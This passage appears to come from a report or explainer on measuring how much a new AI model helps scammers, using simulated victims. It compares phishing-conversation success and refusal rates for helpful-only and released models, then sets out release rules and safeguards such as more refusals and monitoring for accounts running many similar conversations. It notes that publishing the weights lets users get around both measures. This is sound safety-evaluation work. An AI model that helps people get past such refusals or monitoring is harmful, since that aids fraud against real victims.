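| Conversation: old model, helpful-only | 8% | $25 | 100 | 30% | 1% |
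| Conversation: new model, helpful-only | 20% | $10 | 20 | 12% | 1% |
| Conversation: old model, released | 3% | $25 | 100 | 30% | 60% |
| Conversation: new model, released | 5% | $10 | 20 | 12% | 75% |

A full report would include the same table for campaigns and for each language, as well as the released models' results for email. Those results would probably be close to those of the helpful-only models, because requests for phishing emails can look ordinary.

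The new model is hardly better at emails. Its one-point lead has a margin of error of about four points, so a rise of six points or more is unlikely. It is much better at conversations, where someone with ten hours a week for scams could expect about six successes with the old helpful-only model and 30 with the new one. Because the victims are simulated, the fivefold increase is more informative than the counts, and it should be checked in a trial with people.

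The released model refuses more often than its predecessor, but its success rate has still risen, so the refusal rate alone would be misleading.

Before testing, the developer could commit to rules like these:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The margin of error is too wide to rule out a rise that matters | Collect more data before reporting "no change" |
| No meaningful rise in ability | Release as planned and repeat the simulation next time |
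| Ability rises, but the released model's success rate doesn't | Release, warn banks and platforms, and start a trial with people |
| The released model's success rate rises | Strengthen the safeguards and test again before release |
| The developer plans to publish the weights, and the model is clearly better than the best open one | Keep the weights private until a trial with people is complete |

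Under these rules, the email results wouldn't affect the release, but the conversation results would delay it. To bring the released model's success rate back down to its predecessor's 3%, the developer could train it to refuse about 84% of attempts instead of 75%. It would have to check that the model didn't also start refusing honest users, such as novelists or people who want help replying to a date. Alternatively, it could monitor for accounts that run many similar conversations at once, and repeat the test with that monitoring on.

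If the developer planned to publish the weights, users could get around both measures, so the helpful-only model's 20% success rate would be the better guide to the risk.
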